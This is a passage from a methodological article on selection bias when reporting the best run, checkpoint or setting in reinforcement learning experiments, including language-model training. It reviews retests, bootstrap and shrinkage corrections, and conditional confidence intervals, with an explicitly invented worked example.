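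The drawback of the interquartile mean is that it leaves out the worst quarter of the runs. In the earlier illustration where one run in five fails, the mean reward ratio is 0.57, but the interquartile mean of a large sample is 0.70, the same as if no run had failed. With side-effect scores, it would discard the runs that did the most damage. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above every possible score, which would show the failures.

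### Reporting the maximum

The same study tested the effect of reporting a maximum. The published score for CURL, another of the five algorithms, was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was its score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far above CURL's published result. The original comparison had favoured CURL, but when both are scored by the same rule, the evidence strongly supports DER.

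Some of DER's gain under that rule may reflect a real peak during training. A second test removes this possibility. The SUNRISE paper, which also claimed that its algorithm improved on DER, had reported the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect, making all eight settings identical, and again reported the best for each game. This selection alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent lead.

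The size of that effect is plausible. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of eight three-run averages is expected to be too high by 1.42/√3 = 0.82 standard deviations of a single run's score. Because the highest average is selected separately for each game, this bias occurs in all 26 games, and averaging over games doesn't remove it.

### How many runs are enough

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a few runs can be enough if researchers report intervals. To check this, they drew 10,000 samples of each size from 200 runs of DER. A percentile bootstrap that resampled the runs within each game had close to 95% coverage with ten runs per game, for both the median and the interquartile mean. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow.

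Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are much more pessimistic. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, which gave them by far the largest pool of runs in these studies. From it they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each sample size from 10 to 1,000 runs. They conclude that nobody should rely on bootstrap intervals in a general benchmark with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task.

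The number of runs needed for valid confidence intervals depends on how the benchmark weights its tasks. A caption in the paper gives 10, 50 or 100 runs for three weightings, but the figure in the main text is more than 100 when all tasks count equally. Ten runs were enough for a scheme that sets the weights so that no algorithm can rank first just because they favor it. But those intervals were valid because they were very wide. Even at 100 runs, their average width was 0.18 on a scale that mostly spans 0 to 1, too wide to separate similar algorithms. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

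The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they hold the intervals to different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, as a complete ranking does. If eight independent intervals each have 95% coverage, all of them are right only 66% of the time. To compensate, Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted error rate by the number of algorithms times the number of tasks, so each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96%. Ten runs contain very little information about such extreme tails.

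They also average scores differently. Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean because they want failures to count, and they express each score relative to the other algorithms' scores, which also have errors. The interquartile mean leaves out the scores that vary most, so it becomes stable with fewer runs.

Neither threshold applies to a SafeLife paper with four tasks. The ten-run result depends on pooling 26 games. For single games, Agarwal and colleagues found that many bootstrap intervals had less than 95% coverage even with 30 runs.

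The number of runs a comparison needs depends mainly on the size of the difference between the methods. If two methods differ by one standard deviation of their run scores, a two-sided *t*-test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 17 runs per method. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the same chance requires 64 runs per method. Jordan and colleagues conclude that many laboratories can't do enough runs to rank methods reliably and should put more effort into experiments that explain how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% compared performance, but only 35% ran such explanatory experiments.

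### Choosing settings with few runs

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these studies to the problem of champions because its simulation includes selection. Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms on six small tasks and ran every setting in a large sweep 250 times. The two neural-network algorithms had 48 settings each, and the two simpler ones had 72 each. They then simulated 10,000 papers. For each simulated paper, they drew a few runs per setting, kept every algorithm's best setting on each task, and ranked the four algorithms.

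The table shows how often the ranking was wrong.

| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Averaged over the tasks, 27% of rankings were wrong with three runs, 14% with ten and 9% with 30. Swapping two nearly equal algorithms counts as an error, so not every wrong ranking has the wrong algorithm in first place. Patterson and colleagues give a computing time of 2,208 hours for the ten-run version, which is exactly the time the sweep takes. The simulated papers must therefore have reported scores from the same runs used to choose the settings, so the error rates combine ordinary noise with selection bias.

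Patterson and colleagues also plot what they call the bias for DQN, one of the neural-network algorithms, against the number of runs used for choosing. With ten or fewer, it was several times larger when each task got its own setting than when one setting had to serve all six. Both biases approached zero as the number of runs grew. They describe this as overestimation, but the formula they print is

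E[*G* | *θ*\*] − E[*G* | *θ̂*],

where *G* is performance, *θ*\* is the truly best setting and *θ̂* is the one that looked best in the small sample. Both terms are true averages. Their difference is the performance a researcher loses by picking the wrong setting, whereas selection bias is the recorded score of *θ̂* minus its true score. The two can be very different. If all settings are equally good, a wrong choice costs nothing, but selection bias is at its largest.

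The paper's data on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, can roughly illustrate the overestimate. Over 250 runs with default settings, about 70% of DQN agents scored near 20 and 30% near 250, so the true average is about 89. Suppose all 48 settings in a sweep behaved like this.

| Runs per setting | Expected record of the best setting | Excess over the true 89 |
|---|---|---|
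| 3 | 229 | 140 |
| 10 | 167 | 78 |
| 30 | 133 | 44 |
| 100 | 113 | 24 |

With three runs, a given setting has a 2.7% chance of succeeding every time, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 48 settings will do so. The researcher would then report that the method reliably scores 250, although most of its runs fail. Real settings differ in quality, so the excess in an actual sweep would normally be smaller.

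Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one setting for all tasks and then running it again many times. They convert each score into a rank among all results on that task, average the ranks over the six tasks and keep the setting with the highest average. Each setting's score is then based on 18 runs instead of three, and a setting can no longer win through luck on one task. The overall ranking of the algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers, which chose settings using three runs per setting on each task. This is partly a result of the simulation's design, because the re-runs were drawn from the same pool of 250 runs used to determine the correct ranking. Results on individual tasks were still less consistent.

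Using a single setting for all tasks shows how well an algorithm works without special tuning, rather than how well it can do when tuned for one task. One of the neural-network algorithms, DeepQ, looked reliable when each task had its own setting, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. A researcher who only wants a good policy for Lunar Lander has no reason to accept such poor performance.

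Tuning on only some of the tasks saves compute but gives unreliable results. Simulated papers that chose settings on two random tasks with three runs each, then tested on all six, ranked the algorithms correctly only about 40% of the time. The 95% interval for DQN on Lunar Lander ran from 0.05 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Language models

Much current reinforcement learning trains language models to solve math and programming problems. Recent papers in this area typically repeat the training only two or three times, which is too few runs to draw small samples from.

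Repeating a test takes much less compute than repeating training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) tests nine trained models with 20 seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The variation is largest on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by over 3 points. If the 30 answers were independent, the standard deviation couldn't exceed 9.1 points. The larger figures may describe the gap between the best and worst seed, or a seed may affect many answers together. The seeds change only how a finished model samples its answers, so the study measures noise in testing, not variation between training runs.

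Averages over several test sets appear to vary much less between repeated training runs than scores on a single test. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained models three times with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The average over six tests was 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5%, while the scores on AIME24 alone were 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6%. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

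Three runs can give similar results by chance. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.20 points for one model's average over four tests, although the standard deviation on AIME was 5.10. If the four scores varied independently and counted equally, the average would have a standard deviation of about 1.6. In these three runs, high scores on some tests probably happened to offset low scores on others. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three runs.

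Training two methods with the same seeds can make the comparison between them more precise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a small model with GRPO and with a new method, using the same three seeds for both. The new method led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These leads have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with the 0.76 expected if the two methods' results had varied independently. But Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation between paired results when they trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, because graphics processors add randomness that the seed doesn't control.

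Some papers treat test questions as if they were training runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), which trains models that work with images and text, pools 21,342 answers from two seeds and gets a *p*-value of 0.00027 for its method's gain. One seed alone gives 0.0007 and the other 0.09. The pooled value is strong evidence about those two trained models but can't show how a model trained with a third seed would perform. The paper acknowledges this limit, calling its two seeds "variance indicators, not distributions".

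A few seeds can be enough to establish an effect on one metric but not on another. *QLPO* (2026) describes a method for shortening a model's answers. Over three seeds, the method reduced the average length of one model's answers from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens (word fragments), with standard deviations of about 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.0%, a change of less than one standard deviation. *QLPO* claims only the reduction in length as a consistent effect.

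*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a variant of GRPO with the original on three seeds. The variant's lead in the share of problems solved at the first attempt was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, so which method did better depends on the seed. When each model had 256 attempts at a problem, the variant led by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. This lead is more convincing, although the 95% *t* interval for its average runs from 0.8 to 6.0. The seed used for the main experiment had the largest lead on both measures. For either measure, this would happen by chance one time in three, so it is no evidence that anyone chose the seed for its result. But a reader who saw only the main experiment would expect a lead of 4.4 points with 256 attempts, while the average over the three seeds is 3.4.

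## Experiments that test the champion again

Testing a champion again is the most direct way to find out how much luck contributed to its score. An experimenter chooses the champion using one set of results, then collects new ones. The new results had no influence on the choice, so the new score is unbiased, and the average drop from the first score to the second estimates the selection bias.

The drop in a single champion's score is a poor estimate of the selection bias, because luck affects both the original score and the retest. In the earlier SafeLife illustration, 20 equally good checkpoints each played 100 levels once, and the best one's recorded reward ratio was 0.019 too high on average. If each champion then played 100 fresh levels, the drop would average 0.019 with a standard deviation of about 0.020, and roughly one champion in six would do better the second time. Estimating the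 bias therefore takes several champions, although one large retest is enough to measure how good a particular champion is.

The retest must not change the choice of champion, because a researcher who promotes the runner-up after a disappointing retest has turned the retest into another round of selection.

### New episodes, new levels or new training runs

A retest removes only the luck that varies between the first test and the second.

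| New in the retest | Kept the same | Luck removed |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Policy and levels | Chance events within episodes |
| Levels and episodes | Policy | Chance events, and a chance fit to the selection levels |
| Training runs, tested on fresh levels | Method, setting or program | Chance events, a chance fit to the levels, and a lucky training run |

Luck in training is a source of error only if the claim is about the method rather than the saved policy. In the earlier example of the best of five runs, retesting the saved policy would have reproduced nearly all of its lead, whereas training again would have given only the method's average.

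### Champions in evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies, tests all of them, and replaces weak ones with altered copies or mixtures of stronger ones. Each round, called a generation, has a new best policy.

*Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) combines a population of ten neural networks with a conventional learning agent. In every generation, each network plays one to five episodes, depending on the task, and its fitness is its average return. The top 10 to 30% go into the next generation without mutation. The conventional agent learns from the experience of the whole population, and from time to time a copy of it replaces the weakest network.

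Khadka and Tumer test the fittest network of each generation on five task instances and report the average, to shield their results from "any bias of the population size". Reporting the highest fitness of the ten networks instead would give their method an unfair advantage over one that trains a single policy. If all ten were equally good and played one episode each, the highest return would be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations too high.

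The retest score still reflects the real benefit of a population, since the fittest of ten networks may truly be better than a typical one. The score is not systematically too high, but it is noisy, because an average over five episodes has a standard error of 0.45 times the standard deviation of a single episode's score. Khadka and Tumer repeat the training five times and use the standard deviation across runs as their error bar. A 95% *t* interval for the mean of five runs would be 1.24 times as long.

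Another evolutionary method keeps retesting its champion while the search continues. Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for tasks with random starting conditions, where even a fixed policy gets a different return each time. It works as follows:

1. The policy with the highest return in the first round becomes the champion.
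2. The champion plays again in every later round, and its score is the average of all its evaluations.
3. A new policy becomes a challenger if its single return beats the champion's average.
4. The challenger then plays more episodes, at least as many as the champion has played, and takes over only if its average is also higher.

A lucky first return soon has little effect under these rules. If it was 100 points too high and the later evaluations are unbiased, the average over ten evaluations is only 10 points too high. In SARL's procedure, by contrast, a lucky record may stand until another checkpoint beats it.

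Some bias remains because a challenger can still win with a lucky average over several episodes, and the search tests many challengers. The published score should therefore come from episodes that were not used to choose the champion. Retesting also takes more episodes over time. If the champion has played 50 episodes, every challenger must play 50 too.

### Fifty runs to choose and fifty to test

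*An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) used new training runs to retest settings rather than policies. In the Collision task, a vehicle moves along a track of eight positions towards an obstacle. The learner predicts the future reward at each position for a vehicle that always drives forward, using data from a vehicle that turns away half the time at each of the last four positions. This is off-policy learning, because the data come from a different policy than the one being studied. The score is the prediction error, so lower is better.

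Ghiassian and Sutton compared eleven algorithms, testing about 20,000 combinations of algorithm and settings on the same 50 runs of 20,000 steps each. Whenever they picked the best settings, they ran them 50 more times and presented only the new results, except for one algorithm, GTD(0), for which they showed both sets of runs. They chose its settings from 285 candidates (19 values of one setting and 15 of another), yet the errors in the old and new runs did not differ significantly.

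The number of runs explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and the benchmark by Patterson and colleagues. They ran every setting 250 times and found a large bias when they used ten or fewer runs to choose the winner. If ten settings are equally good and their noise is independent, the winner's average overstates its true performance by an expected 0.89 standard deviations of a single run with three runs per setting, 0.49 with ten and 0.22 with 50. The performance lost through a wrong choice, which Patterson and colleagues measured, also shrinks with more runs.

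The Collision task keeps the bias small in other ways. Many of the 285 settings learn too slowly or become unstable, so few are serious candidates. All settings learn from the same 50 streams of data, so an unusually easy stream helps all of them. Unlike a DQN agent, the learner has no influence on the data it receives.

The lack of a significant difference does not mean the bias was zero. The difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so a test would miss a bias of 0.22 about four times in five. The comparison supports the conclusion that choosing on 50 runs did little harm in this case, but that conclusion doesn't extend to choosing on three runs.

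### Retesting the programs in RLDISCOVER

The candidates in *RLDISCOVER* are learning algorithms, so testing one requires training an agent from scratch. Full training for every candidate would take too much compute, so the search eliminates candidates in three stages.

| Stage | Programs | Training steps | Seeds | Test episodes per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | about 230 | 50,000 | 1 | 5 |
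| Validation | about 18 | 200,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Final | 5 | 1 million | 3 | 20 |

The best of the five finalists becomes the champion. One search takes about 87 hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 1,330 hours if every program went through the final stage. The table gives the figures for continuous control tasks; DQN agents train for 500,000 steps in the final stage and play 30 test episodes.

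*RLDISCOVER* acknowledges that the winning score is biased upwards and publishes the score from a new evaluation instead. It compares the two scores for the nine champions based on PPO or DQN. Seven scored 0.001 to 0.071 lower in the new evaluation, and two scored higher. The scores are in fitness, a rescaled return. For the simulated robot Hopper, which has a limit of 4,000 points, a drop of 0.071 would be 284 points.

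The direction of these changes is only weak evidence of bias, because at least seven of nine scores would fall by chance 9% of the time. The size of the changes is about what selection should produce. If the five finalists were equally good, the best three-run average would be too high by 1.16/√3 = 0.67 standard deviations of a single run, on average. Based on the published spreads, this bias is between 0.01 and 0.11 for the five PPO tasks and two of the DQN tasks, CartPole and Lunar Lander.

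The drops may understate the bias if both evaluations used the same seeds. The protocol fixes the training seeds at 0, 42 and 123. *RLDISCOVER* describes the new evaluations as independent but doesn't mention other seeds for most tasks, so the researchers probably reused these three. If they did, something other than the seed must have varied, because the scores changed. But a program that happens to suit the starting weights produced by seed 42 would keep that advantage in the retest and lose it with a new seed.

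Mountain Car is the exception, with ten seeds for both the champion and the baseline. This champion averaged −144.9 over ten seeds, but an earlier test on three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of the three runs never reached the goal. Selection bias would have made the earlier score too high, so the low score was ordinary noise. If one run in five fails, at least two out of three runs will fail about 10% of the time.

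A correct interval would have shown how uncertain the three-run result was. The third run must have scored about −136, which gives a 95% *t* interval of −271 to −87 for those three runs. With ten seeds, the interval is −167 to −123.

The ten Mountain Car seeds also include 0, 42 and 123, and only one of those three failed this time. Either the earlier test used different seeds, or the same seeds led to different outcomes.

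*RLDISCOVER* gives a good reason for the extra seeds, which is that runs on Mountain Car either succeed or fail completely. But the same is true of several robot-arm tasks that stayed at three seeds. Adding runs only after a poor result can bias a set of results upwards, because it retests unlucky scores but not lucky ones.

All of these scores are for agents at the end of training. If they were each agent's highest return during training, retraining with new seeds would not remove the bias, because every new run would have its own lucky peak. A search can use the maximum to rank programs, but a retest should score a checkpoint chosen in advance or test the peak policy again on new episodes.

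### One success in three

One of the largest improvements in *RLDISCOVER* is on pick-place, a task for a simulated robot arm. The baseline's average return is 6.8 and the champion's is 964.7 ± 1359.5, about 141 times as high. The champion's average comes from three runs, which scored 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9.

The number after the ± is a standard deviation with divisor *n*:

√((961.8² + 1922.6² + 960.8²) / 3) = 1359.5.

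Dividing by *n* − 1 = 2 instead gives a standard deviation of 1,665 and a standard error of about 961 (1,665/√3). The 95% *t* interval, from about −3,170 to 5,100, includes the baseline's 6.8, so these runs don't establish that the average return improved.

A higher score in the successful run would not have helped. If two runs score zero and the third scores *x*, the mean and the standard error are both *x*/3, so the interval extends 4.3 times the mean on either side of the mean, whatever the value of *x*.

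Counting successes is more informative here. One success in three gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 91% for the success rate. *RLDISCOVER* concludes, with similar caution, that the search found "a solution that sometimes trains".

Choosing among five finalists weakens the evidence further. If each finalist succeeded on only 10% of seeds, at least one of their 15 runs (three each) would still succeed 79% of the time, and the program that succeeded would probably become the champion. In a retest on three new seeds, it would succeed at least once only 27% of the time.

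*RLDISCOVER* is unclear about whether pick-place was retested. The appendix that lists the new evaluations omits all eight robot-arm and driving tasks, as well as Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. But another appendix implies that every published score for an evolved program comes from a new evaluation.

The result for push, another robot-arm task, is more convincing, although its *t* interval also extends far below zero. The champion's runs scored 240.2, 776.0 and 4459.3, while the best baseline run scored 5.6. If the new program made no difference, all three of its runs would beat all three baseline runs only one time in 20. That probability doesn't account for selection among the finalists, but even the champion's worst run scored more than 40 times the best baseline score.

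### New searches and new tasks

Retraining a champion program shows how reliable that program is, but not how good the champion of another search would be. *RLDISCOVER* repeated the complete search three times on each of eight combinations of task and algorithm. The champions from the repeated searches were better on average than the main results on four combinations and worse on the other four.

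Some differences were large. On a drawer-opening task, the main champion scored the maximum fitness of 1.000, while the repeated searches averaged 0.780. On Lunar Lander, the main champion scored 0.582 and the repeated searches averaged 0.752. The comparison is rough because the scores from the repeated searches may not come from a retest. The even split is not evidence that the researchers published only their luckiest searches, but it suggests that the score of a single champion, even a well-tested one, does not reliably predict what another search would produce.

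A program can also do well on its own task for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. *RLDISCOVER* tested each of four champions on nine simulated walking and running tasks, including the one it had been chosen for. A program developed for the robot Walker2d improved fitness by 0.113 on its own task, but on the other eight it was worse than the baseline by 0.134 on average. It depended on fixed step counts that did not suit the other tasks, a weakness that more seeds on Walker2d would not have revealed. A later search replaced this program, so its poor result doesn't apply to the published champion. The program developed for the robot Humanoid beat the baseline on seven of the other eight tasks, and by 0.157 on average over all eight.

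### The objection to two-stage evaluation

Two-stage evaluation means choosing a setting on a few runs and then measuring it on many new ones. Patterson and colleagues raise two objections to it in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. The second stage measures the chosen setting well but doesn't show whether it was the best one, and the method discards the data from the first stage.

The drawback raised in the first objection is real. Suppose a researcher has ten settings and enough computing for 60 runs. The settings' true reward ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and single runs of the same setting have a standard deviation of 0.07. The best of the ten settings has an expected true reward ratio of 0.737.

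| Use of the 60 runs | Expected published score | Expected true score of the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Six per setting, no retest | 0.749 | 0.727 |
| Three per setting, then 30 new runs of the winner | 0.720 | 0.720 |

The retest removes the selection bias from the published score, but the researcher gets a slightly worse setting because fewer runs went into the choice. The mean of the 30 new runs has a standard error of only 0.013, but those runs don't show that a setting with an expected score of 0.737 was available. A reader who takes 0.720 as the best the method can do will underestimate the method. This matters most when the method is a baseline, since a poorly chosen setting makes any competitor look better.

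More finalists reduce the risk of missing the best setting. *RLDISCOVER* fully trains five programs instead of one, but choosing among them is another round of selection, so its new evaluation is necessary. The earlier stages can still eliminate the best program. *RLDISCOVER* notes that screening after 50,000 steps can discard programs that start slowly but would win after a million, and retesting the champion cannot recover them.

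Leaving the first-stage runs out of the final score reduces its precision only slightly. In the example, the first stage includes only three runs of the winning setting. Adding them to the 30 new runs would reduce the standard error by about 5%, but it would also make the expected score about 0.004 too high, because the setting was chosen partly for its results in those three runs. The other 27 runs used different settings, so they don't measure the winner's performance, but a researcher can still publish them to show how performance depends on the settings.

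## How to report a champion on a limited budget

A researcher who can afford only a few training runs can still publish a champion's scores without selection bias by fixing the selection rule in advance, testing on a second set of levels and including every run in a table. If nobody can test the policies again, calculation can partly replace the second test.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains one method on a SafeLife-like task with five seeds, saves 20 checkpoints per run and proceeds as follows:

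1. Write down the selection rule before training. In this case, the champion of each run is the checkpoint with the highest average reward ratio on the selection levels.
2. Generate 100 selection levels and 100 fresh levels with the same generator settings, and keep the generator's seeds so that others can rebuild them.
3. Play each checkpoint once on every selection level and keep the best one from each run.
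4. Play the five champions ten times on every fresh level and publish all five results.

Researchers have to choose the selection rule before seeing the scores. Different sensible rules lead to different champions, so choosing the rule afterwards amounts to choosing among those champions. When Patterson and colleagues compared four step sizes for DQN on Cartpole, 2<sup>−10</sup> had the best top results, 2<sup>−9</sup> the best average and 2<sup>−7</sup> the best worst-case results.

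Choosing takes 5 × 20 × 100 = 10,000 episodes and testing takes 5 × 100 × 10 = 5,000. If episodes are capped at 1,000 steps, the test needs at most five million steps. One training run might take as many, but it also has to update the network. The fresh levels add very little extra work because a program generates them. A sixth run would take about six hours at the speed Turner and colleagues reported for PPO, and would typically narrow the *t* interval by only 15%.

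| Run | Chosen checkpoint | Reward ratio, selection levels | Reward ratio, fresh levels | Side effects, selection levels | Side effects, fresh levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean | | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
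| Standard deviation | | | 0.064 | | 0.037 |
| Standard error | | | 0.029 | | 0.017 |
| 95% *t* interval | | | 0.57 to 0.73 | | 0.19 to 0.29 |

The text beside the table should give the selection rule, the number of candidates, and the correlation between the two fresh scores. Here, there are 20 candidates in each of five runs, all with the same setting, and the correlation is 0.56.

A failed run should stay in the table. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers commonly exclude animals that perform poorly because they know of genes that cause this, but that no such knowledge justifies dropping a reinforcement learning run. They also advise checking whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range tried. The same check is useful for checkpoints. Run 2's champion is its last checkpoint, so that run might have improved with more training.

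The average reward ratio is 0.02 lower on the fresh levels. Selection would cause a drop of about this size, but slightly harder levels could too. With the variances assumed in the earlier SafeLife illustration, the difference in average difficulty between two sets of 100 levels has a standard deviation of 0.017. To separate the two causes, the researcher can play the last checkpoint of every run once on each fresh level. That takes 500 episodes, and a change in the average of those scores can't come from selection.

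If a level generator is available, playing 1,000 fresh levels once each is better than playing 100 levels ten times each. Both take 1,000 episodes, but under the same assumptions, using fresh levels reduces the standard error of a single policy's reward ratio from 0.015 to 0.005.

### What each number is for

The numbers in the table answer different questions, and most of them disappear if the researcher presents only the best run.

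| Number | Question it answers | If only run 4 is presented |
|---|---|---|
| Run 4's fresh scores, 0.73 and 0.26 | How good is this saved policy on new levels? | Still valid |
| Means, 0.65 and 0.24 | How good is the champion of one run, on average? | Missing |
| Standard errors and *t* intervals | How precisely do five runs determine those means? | Missing; only an error over levels remains |
| Correlation, 0.56 | Do runs that earn more reward also do more damage? | Missing |
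| Number of candidates | How much choice was there? | 100 instead of 20 |

Run 4 also had the highest score on the selection levels, so a researcher could pick it before looking at the fresh results. Its fresh score of 0.73 would then be free of selection bias. Choosing the run with the highest fresh score would bring back selection bias, but only about 0.001 in this example, because the differences between the runs' scores are much larger than the test noise.

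Publishing 0.73 as the method's typical result would be a much larger error. Someone who trains once and keeps the best checkpoint can expect 0.65 on average, and the 95% range for one new run is 0.46 to 0.84.

### Shrinking the champion's score

If nobody can test the champion again, the simplest correction is to move its recorded score towards the average of the candidates. This is called shrinkage, and it removes the part of the champion's lead that is probably luck.

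1. Calculate the average of the candidates' recorded scores and their variance *V*.
2. Estimate the noise variance *s*² from the results on individual levels. If all candidates played the same levels, use the differences between candidates, so that shared level difficulty cancels.
3. Calculate the real share of the variance, *B* = 1 − *s*²/*V*, and set it to zero if it is negative.
4. Add *B* times the champion's lead to the average.

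Suppose the 20 checkpoints of run 1 had an average recorded reward ratio of 0.638 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.010. Then *B* = 1 − 0.000100/0.000256 = 0.61, and the champion's record of 0.67 shrinks to 0.638 + 0.61 × 0.032 = 0.658. It scored even lower on the fresh levels, at 0.64. Shrinkage does not correct for the selection levels being easy for every checkpoint.

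The method assumes that the candidates' true scores follow a roughly normal distribution and that all records are equally noisy. Checkpoints from before the agent learned the task don't fit that distribution. They pull down the average and inflate *V*, so the researcher should leave them out.

With only a few candidates, *V* is very uncertain. Suppose the five champions' recorded scores came from five levels instead of 100, with a noise standard deviation of 0.045. Shrinkage would lower the best score from 0.74 to 0.70. But the 95% confidence interval for the variance allows *B* to range from 0 to 0.92, so the corrected score could be from 0.67 to 0.73.

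Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it estimates the distribution of true scores from the data. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested it in simulations based on the incomes of children from different US neighbourhoods. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region, and did worse where the normal distribution fitted poorly. They also expect the distribution to be hard to estimate from 13 candidates, and most reinforcement learning papers have fewer than 13 runs.

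### Repeating the selection in a bootstrap

A bootstrap can correct the selection bias in a champion's score if it repeats the choice of champion in each resample and scores the winner on the data left out. An ordinary bootstrap cannot correct this bias. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) developed the method for classifiers in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. For a SafeLife run, the data would be a table with 100 levels as rows and 20 checkpoints as columns.

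1. Draw 100 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Apply the original selection rule to these rows to find a winning checkpoint.
3. Score that checkpoint on the rows that the draw missed, about 37 on average.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The average is the corrected score, and the middle 95% of the scores form an interval.

The correction requires no new training or episodes, only the stored result for every checkpoint on every level. If a checkpoint played each level several times, those plays must stay together in the resampling. Applying the correction to each of the five runs gives five corrected scores and an ordinary *t* interval for their mean.

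In simulations with 20 to 1,000 test examples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, the best candidate's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 percentage points too high. The bootstrap removed this bias but was slightly pessimistic. On average, it was 1.3 points more pessimistic than nested cross-validation, a much slower method that repeats the whole selection on separate parts of the data. With 20 examples, the difference was 3.4 points. One reason is that each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which makes selection less reliable than it would be on the full data.

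The method assumes that the rows are independent examples of the cases that matter. This is reasonable for generated levels, but a researcher who compares settings and wants to generalise to new training runs has to use runs as rows. With three runs per setting, 22% of resamples contain all three and leave none for scoring. The average resample leaves out fewer than one run, compared with 1.6 when there are five runs per setting.

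*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that resamples groups of examples instead of single ones. In its example, 1,000 rows shrink to ten. A typical set of training runs would supply even fewer rows, only three to five.

### Intervals that allow for the selection

Andrews and colleagues instead calculate what the champion's record should look like given that it won. If the noise is normal and independent between candidates, the winner's record *x* comes from a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's record *a*. For a true score *μ* and noise *σ*, the probability of a winning record no higher than *x* is

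*F*(*μ*) = [Φ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*) − Φ((*a* − *μ*)/*σ*)] / [1 − Φ((*a* − *μ*)/*σ*)].

The corrected estimate is the value of *μ* that makes this probability 0.5, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low. A 95% interval runs from the value that makes the probability 0.975 to the value that makes it 0.025. This conditional interval has 95% coverage whichever candidate wins.

The table applies the formula to a champion with a recorded reward ratio of 0.70 and noise of 0.02. The usual 95% interval would be 0.66 to 0.74.

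| Runner-up's record | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.660 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 0.690 | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| 0.698 | 0.56 | −0.04 to 0.72 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. A narrow win suggests the true score is lower than the reported one, but gives little information about how much lower, so the interval becomes very wide. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the "exploding interval problem". The problem will often arise with checkpoints, because the best-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints leads the second by only about 0.009 on average at this noise level.

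A simultaneous interval avoids the problem by being wide enough to cover all candidates at once. For 20 independent candidates, its multiplier is 3.02 instead of 1.96, which gives 0.64 to 0.76. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method, which involves computing a 99.5% simultaneous interval first and then the conditional interval within it. In this example, the hybrid interval cannot extend beyond 0.63 to 0.77. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in randomised experiments, also describes the hybrid as the remedy for extremely long intervals.

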